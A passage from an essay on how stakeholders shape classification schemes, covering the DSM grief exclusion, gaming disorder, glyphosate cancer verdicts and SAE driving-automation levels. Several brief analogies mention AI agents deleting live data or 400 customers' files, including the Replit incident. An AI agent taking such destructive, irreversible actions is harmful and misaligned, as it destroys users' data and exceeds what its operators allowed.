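One of the ten changes that Moynihan and colleagues counted as widening a definition concerned grief. Suppose a woman's husband died five weeks ago. Since then she has felt low nearly all the time, slept badly, eaten little, been constantly tired and found it hard to concentrate. She has had five of the nine symptoms of major depression for more than two weeks.

Under DSM-IV, a doctor would usually not have diagnosed her with depression, because the manual excluded people in the first two months after a death. It made exceptions for signs of something worse, such as suicidal thoughts, a feeling of worthlessness or serious difficulty functioning. DSM-5 removed the exclusion. A doctor can now diagnose her two weeks after the death, although a note in the manual advises using clinical judgement to distinguish depression from normal grief.

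Supporters of the change argued that the exclusion made no sense. If the woman had the same symptoms because her husband had left her or she had lost her job, she would have qualified for the diagnosis. The psychiatrists Sidney Zisook and Kenneth Kendler reviewed the research in 2007 and concluded that depression after a death resembles other depression in most respects. Supporters also feared that doctors would dismiss a dangerous illness as grief, and that insurers would refuse to pay for treatment without a diagnosis.

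Critics accepted much of the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. Jerome Wakefield and colleagues, also in 2007, found that reactions to other losses looked much like reactions to a death. They argued that the manual should therefore extend the exclusion to people who had divorced or lost their jobs, rather than remove it for the bereaved. In 2011 the psychiatrist Ramin Mojtabai reported that people who had experienced a single, brief depression after a death were no more likely to become depressed over the next three years than people who had never been depressed. This suggests that at least some of them had experienced ordinary grief.

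The similarity between grief and other reactions to loss shows only that the manual should treat them alike. Whether to count both as depression or neither depends on whether it is worse to miss a suicidal widow or to tell thousands of grieving people that they have a mental disorder. Mojtabai's result favours the critics for short, mild cases. But the old exceptions depended on a doctor noticing suicidal thoughts, which a patient may hide.

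Regulators had already approved many antidepressants for major depression, so widening its definition enlarged the drug companies' market without any new trials. Eight of the 12 members of the panel that proposed the change had ties to industry. Pfizer and Lilly, which sold antidepressants, each had ties to five members.

But the DSM-IV panel kept the exclusion even though all its members had ties. If ties alone determined the outcome, that panel should have removed it. The research changed between the two decisions, and supporters of removal had an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's income. As with the European code's treatment of discrimination, the decision suited the companies with a stake in it, but there was also a respectable reason for it.

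Public criticism may have had an effect too. The 2022 revision added a separate diagnosis, prolonged grief disorder, which an adult can receive only at least 12 months after the death. Aftab writes that the panel reportedly set a more cautious threshold than the research supported, to avoid a public backlash.

### Gaming disorder

The video game industry wanted fewer diagnoses. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the international classification that countries use to record illness and causes of death. In May 2019 its member states adopted a new edition, which includes gaming disorder. A person with the disorder has lost control over gaming, gives it priority over other parts of life, and keeps playing despite the harm it does. The pattern must seriously impair the person's life and normally last at least 12 months.

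Trade associations for games companies in several countries asked the WHO to reconsider gaming disorder, arguing that the evidence was too weak. Unlike a drug company, which may profit from a new diagnosis, games companies had reason to oppose one that suggests their product can make people ill. A games company that wrote the classification would probably have left the disorder out, much as a developer might leave "agent deletes the wrong files" off a list of agent risks.

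However, some scholars outside the games industry made a similar case. In 2017 Espen Aarseth and more than two dozen others published an open letter asking the WHO to drop the proposal. They argued that the research was poor, that the proposed criteria borrowed too much from drug addiction and gambling, and that a diagnosis could stigmatise millions of healthy players. Some heavy gaming might also be a way of coping with depression or anxiety, and a doctor who treated the gaming could then miss the real problem.

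Clinicians and public health researchers who supported the WHO replied that people were already asking for help, and that without a diagnosis it was hard to fund treatment or train staff. They also pointed out that someone who plays a great deal without serious harm doesn't meet the criteria. The American Psychiatric Association had been more cautious, listing internet gaming disorder in 2013 only as a condition for further study.

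The scholars' objections show why an author's stake in an argument is a poor guide to whether it is right. The companies had an obvious motive to call the evidence weak, but it may have been weak anyway. The WHO was right not to give the companies a veto, but dismissing Aarseth's letter because the industry liked it would have been a mistake.

### Which way an interest pushes

Whether an author with a stake in a list makes it too short or too long depends on what the author sells. A company whose product causes the harm wants fewer categories and higher thresholds, while a company that sells the remedy wants the opposite. Specialists can share the remedy seller's incentive without taking any industry money, because a new disorder brings them patients, research grants and status.

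Both kinds of company write about AI agents. Suppose a standards committee is deciding how to classify an agent's deletion of 400 customers' files. The developer might want a threshold high enough to exclude it. A firm that sells software for monitoring agents might want any unexpected deletion, even of one file, to count as an agent going rogue. If every firm had to investigate every such deletion, staff would soon start ignoring the alerts, including those about serious losses, even though the monitoring firm's list would look thorough.

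Checking only for missing categories would not reveal this problem. The committee would also have to ask how many more events a new category or lower threshold would bring in, what it would cost to deal with them, and who would be paid to do it. The medical panels mostly didn't ask these questions. The American Psychiatric Association will soon face them more often. In January 2026 it published a plan for the next DSM (*APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM*, 2026), and the committee behind the plan wants to revise the manual continuously instead of in occasional large editions.

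## Chemicals: three verdicts on glyphosate

Moynihan and colleagues could not tell whether drug companies' money had widened the definitions of diseases, because they had no comparison group. The case of glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup and the world's most widely used weedkiller, comes closer to having one. Bodies with very different interests have judged whether it causes cancer, including its manufacturer, government regulators, and a panel of mostly academic scientists at the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization.

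The manufacturer was Monsanto, which the German company Bayer has since bought. The regulators include the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA).

| Body | Date | Question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monsanto, in a review signed by three outside scientists | 2000 | Is Roundup safe for people? | No health risk to humans |
| IARC | March 2015 | Can glyphosate cause cancer? | Probably |
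| EFSA | November 2015 | Is glyphosate safe enough to approve in the EU? | Unlikely to cause cancer in humans |
| EPA | September 2016 | Does glyphosate cause cancer at the doses people are likely to meet? | Not likely |

IARC brought together 17 experts from 11 countries for eight days and reviewed about 1,000 studies. IARC (2015) reports "limited" evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in people, mainly from studies of farmers and other workers with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. The panel found "sufficient" evidence in laboratory animals and "strong" evidence that glyphosate is genotoxic, meaning it damages DNA. Based on these findings, IARC placed glyphosate in Group 2A, the second-highest of its five groups.

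### Hazard and risk

IARC classifies hazards, which are things that can cause harm under some circumstances. Risk also depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard. IARC groups substances by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer, not by how dangerous they are. Plutonium and processed meat are both in Group 1 because the evidence for each is convincing.

Regulators have to decide whether people may use a product, so they ask about risk. The EPA's 2016 evaluation mostly considered the small amounts of glyphosate the public consumes in food and drink. A groundskeeper whose leaking backpack sprayer soaks his shirt for several hours gets a much larger dose. IARC's panel gave considerable weight to studies of heavily exposed people like him. So it could be true that glyphosate can cause cancer and also that bread with traces of it is safe to eat.

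Benbrook (2019), in *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, argues that IARC's panel would probably not have chosen Group 2A if it had accepted the limits on scope that the EPA and EFSA worked within. Benbrook has been a paid expert witness for people suing over Roundup since 2016, so he had no obvious reason to make the regulators' verdict look more reasonable.

But scope can't explain the whole disagreement, because one regulator asked nearly the same question as IARC and gave a different answer. *EU hazard classification of glyphosate* (Ryan and Rasenberg, 2023) describes the two steps in which the European Union assesses pesticides. A committee at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) first judges a substance's hazards, and EFSA then combines those with information about the substance's use to judge the risk. In 2017 and in May 2022, ECHA's committee concluded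 that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen.

EFSA offered another explanation, according to GreenFacts, a website that summarises scientific reports. EFSA assessed glyphosate alone, while IARC also assessed the products people spray, which contain other chemicals. In one study that Benbrook cites, a Roundup product damaged the DNA of human blood cells at a fiftieth of the concentration that pure glyphosate required. However, this explanation is also incomplete, because IARC's panel found strong evidence of genotoxicity for pure glyphosate as well.

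The distinction between hazard and risk also applies to AI agents. In the reconstruction of the Replit incident, for example, agents wiped the live data with only one of the two database setups. A list of hazards would include deleting live data, because agents can do it. A firm with the safer setup could reasonably call its own risk low. But if that firm's assessment became the official category, it would hide the hazard from everyone with the other setup.

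### Company tests and published tests

The EPA and IARC also relied on different evidence. Benbrook counted the genotoxicity tests each body cited in its main tables and separated tests that companies had submitted to regulators from tests in the published literature. He counted a test as positive if it found a statistically significant effect at one or more doses.

| Substance tested | Company tests | Positive | Published tests | Positive |
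|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure glyphosate | 52 | 1 (2%) | 52 | 35 (67%) |
| Weedkillers containing glyphosate | 43 | 0 | 65 | 49 (75%) |
| AMPA, which forms when glyphosate breaks down | 0 | – | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| All | 95 | 1 (1%) | 122 | 89 (73%) |

Part of this gap comes from the choice of test. More than half of the company tests (51 of 95) looked for mutations in bacteria, and none found any. The EPA requires only one such test for a pesticide's active ingredient. Benbrook points out that these tests are cheap and that companies kept running them long after everyone expected a negative result. Academics preferred tests that look directly for DNA damage. These made up 68 of the 122 published tests and were positive 87% of the time.

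A fairer comparison uses a test that both groups ran often. One such test looks in living mammals for micronuclei, small fragments that show chromosome damage. For glyphosate and its products, companies reported positive results in 1 of 29 of these tests, while published papers reported them in 9 of 19. The gap is smaller than in the full table, but still large.

Either side's results could be misleading. Academics find it easier to publish positive results than negative ones, which would raise the share of published tests that were positive, although about 27% were negative. Company scientists sometimes saw an effect but recorded the test as negative because they judged the dose excessive or the route of exposure irrelevant to people. Those judgments may be sound, and the EPA similarly said that the only positive results in living animals came at doses too high to matter for human health.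 But companies with a product to sell were still deciding which effects to count.

Benbrook had a stake too, because he had worked for plaintiffs, and he disclosed it. A charity's grant supported the paper, and he says that lawyers had no role in it. His counts come from the EPA's and IARC's own tables, so critics can check them without trusting him. Counting the tests doesn't show how much weight each one should get, which is harder to decide.

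IARC's panel considered only evidence that outsiders could read. It accepted industry studies on the same terms, but left out some that were available only as summary tables without enough detail to check. In a 2019 document quoted by Bayer, the EPA called its own evaluation "more robust" because IARC considered only published work. Both rules are defensible. IARC's rule lets other scientists check the verdict, and counting unpublished studies, as the EPA did, brings in negative results that nobody had a reason to publish. But each rule also made one answer more likely before the reviewers weighed any studies.

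### IARC's rules on conflicts of interest

Everyone whom IARC considers inviting to a panel must first declare relevant jobs, consulting, investments and research funding. What they may do depends on the answers:

- **Working group members** have no conflicting interests. They write the text and decide the classification.
- **Invited specialists** have useful knowledge but also a conflict. They can read the drafts and speak, but they take no part in the evaluation.
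- **Representatives and observers** come from public agencies, companies and other groups. The glyphosate meeting had a representative from the EPA and an observer from Monsanto.

This is close to the compromise that Cosgrove and Krimsky proposed for psychiatry.

Despite the rules, critics suggested that Christopher Portier, the invited specialist on glyphosate, had been working for law firms that were suing Monsanto. IARC (2018) replied that it knew of no such contract at the time of the meeting. Portier had declared a part-time role at the Environmental Defense Fund, an environmental campaign group, and IARC published this two months before the meeting. No panel member reported that he had tried to exert undue influence. He later testified for plaintiffs against Monsanto. A declaration made before a meeting can't reveal work that someone takes on afterwards, and the American Psychiatric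 Association's rules had the same gap.

A more substantial criticism is that newer results, not yet published, from a study of more than 50,000 American farmers and other pesticide users would have changed the verdict. The study's published results showed no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, but IARC's panel gave them limited weight, partly because the study had not followed people for long. The newer results covered more years and also showed no link. Aaron Blair, who chaired the panel, was a senior researcher on the study.

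IARC answered that its rules exclude unpublished data, that the results came out 30 months after the meeting, and that they agreed with those the panel had considered. When lawyers asked Blair whether anything Monsanto's side had shown him had changed his opinions on glyphosate and lymphoma, he answered "No". IARC was right to apply its rule consistently. But longer follow-up would have addressed one of the panel's own reasons for discounting the study, so the critics' objection about the evidence had some merit.

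Reuters also compared a draft of IARC's report with the final version and reported that edits had favoured the "probable" verdict. According to IARC, most of the changes concerned a review co-written by a Monsanto scientist, which the panel thought lacked the detail needed for an independent assessment. IARC doesn't publish its drafts or record who changed what, to protect panel members from outside pressure. As a result, outsiders can't easily check IARC's account, much as they can't check the American Psychiatric Association's.

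Kabat (2019) argues more broadly, in *Who's Afraid of Roundup?*, that IARC counts any evidence that something might cause cancer, however little it has to do with the amounts people encounter. Other critics say that IARC thinks everything causes cancer, since it had placed only one of about 1,000 agents in its lowest group, "probably not carcinogenic". IARC replies that it picks agents that somebody already suspects of causing cancer, and that it found 502 of 1,003 "not classifiable". That is a reasonable answer, but a body that examines only suspected carcinogens will rarely conclude that one is probably not carcinogenic, and readers who don't know how IARC chooses agents could easily misread its list.

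### The review that Monsanto helped to write

Monsanto could influence the evidence that IARC's panel and the EPA read, though it had no seat on the panel and no vote at the EPA. The 2000 review listed three outside scientists, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, as its authors. In 2017 a lawsuit made public an email in which a Monsanto employee suggested that the company save money on a new paper by writing it itself. The employee wrote that the outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", as they had for the 2000 review.

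The journal retracted the review in November 2025, eight years after the email became public, as Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports. By then other papers had cited it 614 times. The journal's editor, Martin van den Berg, said nobody had brought the matter to him until two researchers, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, asked for a retraction that July. The main reason he gave was that Monsanto employees appeared to have co-written the paper without being named as authors. He also objected that its conclusions about cancer relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies when other studies existed. According to the retraction notice, as summarized in Nestle (2026), the authors may also have received undisclosed payment from Monsanto.

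Bayer maintains that the paper's acknowledgements made Monsanto's involvement clear by thanking its scientists for "significant contributions". Thanking someone for help doesn't tell readers that the person wrote part of the paper. In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) argue that the journal should reverse the retraction.

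The retraction doesn't show that glyphosate causes cancer, and the regulators' verdict never depended on one paper. The EPA says it reviews more than 6,000 studies and that its next assessment won't rely on the retracted one, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). But the case is better evidence of a company's influence than anything in the history of the DSM or the European code, because it includes a document in which an employee describes what the company did. It also shows that a company can influence a classification without writing any of it, in a way that checking the membership of the regulators' committees would not reveal.

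### Courts and regulators since 2022

In June 2022 a US appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, threw out the human-health part of an EPA decision on glyphosate. The EPA had written that the data did not allow a conclusion about non-Hodgkin lymphoma, yet it chose "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans", the most reassuring of its five categories. The judges held that the evidence didn't support that choice and that the agency had not followed its own guidelines. They did not rule on whether glyphosate causes cancer. Some EPA researchers and a panel of outside experts the agency had convened had also criticised the classification, according to EHN's *New analysis raises questions about EPA’s classification on glyphosate weed killer*. The EPA withdrew its decision that September and began a new assessment.

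In June 2026, before the new assessment was ready, the US Supreme Court gave the EPA's earlier judgement great legal force. John Durnell had won more than $1 million in Missouri because Roundup's label didn't warn of cancer. The Court reversed the award by seven votes to two, as Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026) reports. It reasoned that federal law requires Monsanto to use the EPA-approved label, so nobody can sue the company under state law for leaving out a warning. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in her dissent that an approved label can still lack a necessary warning, and noted that the EPA had once fined Monsanto over a label the agency had approved.

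The appeals court had found the EPA's reasoning inadequate, but the label still protected the company. A narrow federal AI law that overrode state laws could likewise leave people with no legal claim when an agent's honest mistakes harm them.

*Trotz Sieg vor höchstem US-Gericht* (Maurin, 2026) reports that lawsuits on grounds other than missing warnings continue. On 20 November a judge approved a $7.25 billion settlement that could end much of the litigation.

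That same week, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health released reviews of the evidence. One found an association between glyphosate products and blood cancers in people, and another found that glyphosate caused several types of tumour in laboratory animals, according to Inland News Today's *Federal scientists flag new cancer concerns with common herbicide* (2026). The reviews put a government body much closer to IARC's view than to the EPA's.

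But public bodies can have a stake in the answer too. The institutes belong to the health department under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has argued for years that glyphosate is dangerous. *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026) points this out and argues that the reviews contain no new data and show little sign of a link. Kennedy's views and Monsanto's profits are both good reasons for outsiders to check the reviews and the company's tests, though neither makes the results wrong.

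*EPA and HHS Expand Scientific Review of Glyphosate* (Martin, 2026) reports that the health department and the EPA agreed in September to share research on glyphosate, though the EPA alone will decide whether it stays on the market. The EPA took comments until 23 November on which studies to consider. This time the agency will also examine exposure at work, which its 2016 evaluation largely left out.

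The European Commission renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years in 2023. Campaigners challenged the renewal, and on 30 October 2026 they were still waiting for the EU's General Court to rule, according to Agir pour l'Environnement, one of the claimants (*Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?*, 2026). Another group sued the Commission in September for failing to carry out a glyphosate judgment that the group had already won (Aurelia Stiftung, *Glyphosat*, 2026).

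### How Europe classifies other chemicals

Few chemicals get as much attention as glyphosate. The EU has two ways of classifying chemical hazards, and in the more common one, companies classify the chemicals themselves. A firm that makes or imports a hazardous chemical compares the available evidence with criteria in EU law, decides which hazard categories apply, and puts the matching warnings on the label. It also reports its classification to ECHA, which publishes it in an online inventory.

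The second track covers substances where a mistake would matter most, such as those that may cause cancer, and the active ingredients of pesticides. A national authority or a company proposes a classification, ECHA's committee assesses it, and the Commission writes the result into law. Every supplier must then use it. Glyphosate's binding classification covers serious eye damage and harm to aquatic life, but not cancer.

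Companies on the first track can classify the same chemical differently. The difference may be justified if one firm's product contains an impurity that another's does not. A firm may also have read the evidence more generously because a milder label helps sales. EU law requires companies that disagree to make every effort to settle on one classification, but it doesn't require them to reach agreement. In 2024 the EU began requiring a company to explain why it departs from the most severe classification in the inventory.

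The inventory at least makes such disagreements visible. If AI developers had to publish their classifications in the same way, a buyer might find that one had classified the deletion of 400 customers' files as a product fault and another had classified it as the result of excessive permissions granted by the customer, and could ask the second developer why.

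## Road vehicles: the levels of driving automation

A carmaker that classifies its own driving software has more freedom than a European chemical company, which has to compare the evidence about its product with criteria in law. The software's category depends on what the carmaker intends the driver to do. The categories are the six "levels of driving automation", which the engineering society SAE International first published in 2014 as standard J3016. Several governments have since written them into their rules, so a company's choice of level can determine whether it needs a permit to test a car.

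### The six levels

The levels divide driving into three jobs: steering and controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it, and taking over when the system can't continue. The following table is based on SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Taking over | Where it works |
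|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1. Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2. Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3. Conditional automation | System | System | A person, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
| 4. High automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
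| 5. Full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could drive |

Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead is Level 1. If the car also keeps itself in the middle of the lane, it is Level 2. At Level 3, a car might drive itself through a slow freeway jam while the person in the driver's seat answers emails, but they have to take over when the car alerts them. A taxi that needs no driver within one city is Level 4.

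The most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3, where the driver changes from the person to the system. At Level 2 and below, the person is driving even with both hands off the wheel.

### Who wrote the levels

SAE's On-Road Automated Driving committee maintains the standard and has worked on it with the international standards body ISO since 2018. SAE's committees include manufacturers, developers, researchers, non-governmental organisations and government experts, according to SAE International (2024). Members are supposed to act as individuals rather than represent their employers.

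Their employers still have a stake in the result. SAE Update (2021) reports that Daniel Smith, a lawyer at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, helped develop the 2018 and 2021 versions. Smith had previously been a senior official at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. A Nissan employee drew the standard's graphics, and by 2022 the task force's chair worked at Toyota.

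But the basic scheme came from a government body, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, which had published its own levels in a study of the legal consequences of automation. SAE largely adopted them, added Level 5 and wrote supporting definitions. So carmakers didn't invent the scheme to suit themselves, although one of the SAE committee's principles was to be "consistent with current industry practice".

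### How the levels became official

On 30 May 2013, NHTSA published its own five levels, numbered 0 to 4, in its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles* (date from Crowell & Moring, *Recent Developments in Self-Driving Vehicles*, 2013). Level 4 covered any car that could drive itself for an entire trip. SAE splits these cars between Levels 4 and 5. NHTSA put automatic emergency braking at Level 1, but SAE does not count it toward a car's level because it intervenes only for a moment. A car whose only automation is emergency braking is therefore Level 0 under SAE's system.

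In September 2016, NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* replaced these levels with SAE's to end the confusion caused by several definitions. Manufacturers would choose the level, and NHTSA would tell them if it disagreed. The agency also promised to publish an objective method of classification. SAE's 2021 edition states that no complete set of tests could conclusively verify the level of an automated driving system.

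In March 2017, SAE's representative, William Gouse, testified to a House subcommittee, aiming to get its J3016 standard into federal policy and state law, according to Mobility Engineering's *SAE Standards News* (2017). All four witnesses were SAE members, and one, from the car-parts supplier Bosch, praised NHTSA's decision. SAE gives the standard away, so it stood to gain influence rather than sales.

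NHTSA's 2016 policy included a model for state laws, which suggested that states treat the human as the driver at Levels 1 and 2, and consider treating the system as the driver at Levels 3 to 5. In 2017 Nevada defined a "fully autonomous vehicle" as one whose system is designed to function at Level 4 or 5. California's testing rules apply to vehicles that meet SAE's definition of Level 3, 4 or 5. SAE describes use of its standard as "entirely voluntary", but companies that want to test driverless cars in California must follow its definitions.

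### How a manufacturer chooses the level

A manufacturer can classify a feature by answering five questions:

1. Does it steer or control speed continuously, rather than just in emergencies? If not, it is Level 0.
2. Does it do both at once? If it does only one, it is Level 1.
3. Does it also watch the road and respond to everything that a driver would have to? If not, it is Level 2.
4. Can it always bring the car to a reasonably safe stop when something goes wrong, without a person's help? If not, it is Level 3.
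5. Can it drive wherever a typical person could? If not, it is Level 4, and if so, Level 5.

The answers to these questions come from the manufacturer's design and its instructions to the user, so an inspector could not determine them on a test track. SAE describes levels as "assigned, rather than measured".

Suppose two carmakers sell identical freeway software. One tells buyers to watch the road at all times, while the other says they can read a book because the car will warn them in good time if it needs help. The first company's feature is Level 2 and the second's is Level 3, even if the cars perform identically on every test drive.

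Poor performance doesn't automatically change the level. A Level 5 car that reaches a road it can't handle is still Level 5. If the person in a Level 3 car falls asleep, SAE still classifies them as the one ready to take over.

Outsiders can challenge a classification if the facts about the design contradict it. For example, a feature that sometimes relies on a remote employee to take over is Level 3, whatever its maker calls it. In *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (Brooke and Visnic, 2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee, said that a company that sold a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would risk serious liability. That risk discourages companies from choosing too high a level, but not from choosing one that is too low, which leaves responsibility with the driver and may avoid the need for a permit.

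### Tesla's Level 2 software

Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control. Tesla also sold a more capable option called Full Self-Driving, and in late 2020 it began letting selected customers try a test version on city streets.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Tesla what the software was. That December, a Tesla lawyer replied that Full Self-Driving was "representative of SAE Level 2", according to Autoblog (2021). Tesla had also told the department that the test version could not recognise or respond to emergency vehicles, construction zones or road debris, among other things. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reports that even the finished version would remain Level 2.

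If the system had been classified as Level 3 or above, Tesla would have needed a state permit for this testing. Permit holders had to use trained test drivers, show that they could pay $5 million in damages, report collisions within 10 days, and report each year how often the system had disengaged. None of these requirements applied to Tesla's customers, who were trying out unfinished software on public roads.

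The DMV checked Tesla's claim for itself. Its director, Steve Gordon, later told a state senator that officials had watched demonstrations and consulted experts at the University of California, Berkeley. They agreed on Level 2 because they found that the car could not safely perform the whole driving task by itself.

That finding doesn't settle the matter, because SAE's rules count a prototype designed to become a Level 4 product as Level 4 during testing, even if a test driver has to supervise it constantly. The law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman argued that Tesla was testing such a prototype. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had repeatedly promised cars that would drive themselves, but Tesla employees told the DMV in March 2021 that he had overstated how soon this would happen, according to Engadget's *Tesla told the California DMV Elon Musk exaggerated Full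 Self-Driving timeline*. If a company's chief executive and its lawyers describe different intentions, watching the car can't show which description is right.

Judging prototypes by what they can already do would cause a different problem. The worse a driverless prototype performed, the more easily its maker could argue that it needs no permit, even though the worst-performing prototypes most need trained test drivers.

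The Level 2 classification later counted against Tesla. In 2022 the DMV accused the company of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Tesla replied that the department had left a ban on "self-driving" out of its draft regulations and had never objected to the names, InsideEVs reports. According to CleanTechnica (2016), however, a 2016 DMV draft would have reserved "self-driving" and "autopilot" for advertising cars at Level 3 or above.

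In December 2025 the California DMV adopted a judge's conclusion that Tesla's use of the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" was misleading and broke state law (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*). In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. By then Tesla had added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. Every Tesla on sale at the start of 2026 still needed a driver in the front seat (SlashGear's *California Demands Tesla Stop Calling Its Cars 'Self-Driving'*).

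Tesla has also used a version of the software in a taxi service that opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. It reports the service's crashes to NHTSA under the category "automated driving system", which covers Levels 3 to 5. Closely related software can therefore fall on either side of the main boundary, between Levels 2 and 3, depending on what Tesla uses it for.

### Safety and inattentive drivers

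Critics complain that the levels don't indicate how safe a car is. A car with a well-designed Level 2 system may crash less often than one with a poorly designed Level 4 system. Automatic emergency braking doesn't raise a car's level, even though David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told the same 2017 hearing that these systems, combined with warnings, had halved front-to-rear crashes (U.S. House of Representatives).

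SAE replies that the levels describe function and were never a safety rating. The standard imposes no requirements, and SAE warns readers not to conclude that a feature is unsafe because it doesn't meet the definition of Level 4. Level 4 is also not meant to be "better" than Level 2. This is a fair defence of the definitions, but SAE chose to number the levels from 0 to 5, which makes them look like a ranking.

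SAE has also been inconsistent about who the standard is for. Wendling called it an engineering document that is "not really aimed at the general public". But the standard's principles include being useful in law, media and public discourse, and Gouse told Congress that it was designed to help consumers too.

The other main criticism is that the levels hide drivers' inattention. Level 2 by definition gives the driver the job of watching the road, even when the driver is looking at a phone. NHTSA warned in 2016 that drivers might trust Level 2 systems too much and stop supervising them, and Zuby raised the same concern. Users could easily defeat Tesla's early attention check, which sensed hands on the steering wheel, by hanging a weight on the wheel, and some left the driver's seat.

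SAE covers driver monitoring in separate documents, which is reasonable for a committee that only defines terms. But regulators who adopt the levels without those documents also adopt the assumption that the driver is paying attention.

Carmakers have also complained about confusion. In March 2022 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2022), whose members make nearly 99% of the cars and light trucks sold in the United States, asked SAE to help clarify the difference between Level 2 and Levels 3 to 5, particularly in the responsibility of the person in the driver's seat. A clearer boundary could prevent crashes, and would also make it easier to blame drivers for crashes at Level 2.

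The wording may change because ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international version of the standard, is now listed for revision.

### NHTSA's crash-reporting order

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered more than 100 companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver-assistance systems. Carmakers could therefore no longer avoid federal crash reporting by classifying a system as Level 2 instead of a higher level.

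The order applied if the system had been in use at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash, even if it handed control back to the driver one second before impact. Companies had to report a Level 2 crash within a day of learning about it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, a vehicle had to be towed, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist.

The first data, published in June 2022, covered 392 Level 2 crashes over about ten months, 273 of them involving Teslas. This doesn't show that Teslas were more dangerous, because Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while other carmakers may learn of a crash only if a customer complains. The data also didn't include how far each company's customers had driven with the system on.

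NHTSA amended the order in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The 2025 amendment gave companies five days instead of one to file the most urgent reports. It also stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes when the only reason to report them was that a vehicle needed towing. If a Level 2 car steers into a parked van and has to be towed, but no airbag inflates and nobody is hurt, its maker no longer has to report the crash. The maker of a Level 4 car would still have to report the same crash, so the manufacturer's choice of level matters again for less severe crashes.

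NHTSA can also order recalls at any level of automation. After reviewing 956 crashes involving Autopilot, it found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the checks on drivers' attention. The agency found this problem by studying what drivers did, and the system's level alone could not have revealed it.

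### The British test

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government decides which cars are self-driving, using a two-part test instead of SAE's levels. The manufacturer must have designed the car to travel autonomously, meaning that nobody needs to monitor the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The car must also be able to travel this way safely and legally.

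The first part resembles SAE's approach because it depends on design intent. The second adds a judgement of safety, which SAE leaves out. The government has to make that judgement using published principles, which must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. It can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if a car no longer passes.

Authorisation also changes who is responsible. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives, and an authorised company answers for it instead. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car without authorisation in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself.

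A British carmaker could still avoid the test by telling drivers to keep watching the road, as Tesla did in California, but it would then have to market the car as one that needs a driver. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how strictly officials will apply the test.

### Levels for AI agents

Published proposals for levels of agent autonomy differ on whether to rely on design or behaviour. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Like SAE, they treat the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. But they also propose that an outside body issue certificates based partly on tests of how much help an agent needs to perform well. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring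 AI Agent Autonomy*, instead inspect the code that controls an agent, without running it, to see what the agent may do and when a person must approve. Neither a stated role nor an approval step in the code shows whether people review requests properly. If a clerk approves an agent's request to delete 400 customers' files without reading the list, the developer could accurately describe the clerk as the approver and blame the clerk for the loss. Records of how often users read or reject such requests would show how far they act as approvers in practice.

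## Aviation: how the 737 MAX's failures were rated

A carmaker chooses its software's automation level by deciding what the driver is supposed to do. Aircraft makers have less freedom, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines the categories of failure and sets a limit for each. But the maker does much of the work of assigning failures to those categories, and its ratings can depend on what it expects pilots to do. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly correct a fault in new flight-control software on its 737 MAX. The software went wrong on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

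### The severity classes

Before airlines can fly a new design, its manufacturer has to show the FAA how the systems could fail. The manufacturer classifies each failure by the harm it would do, and more harmful failures have to be rarer. The limits below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance. The last column applies them to a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

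| Class | Effect | Highest average frequency | In the invented fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
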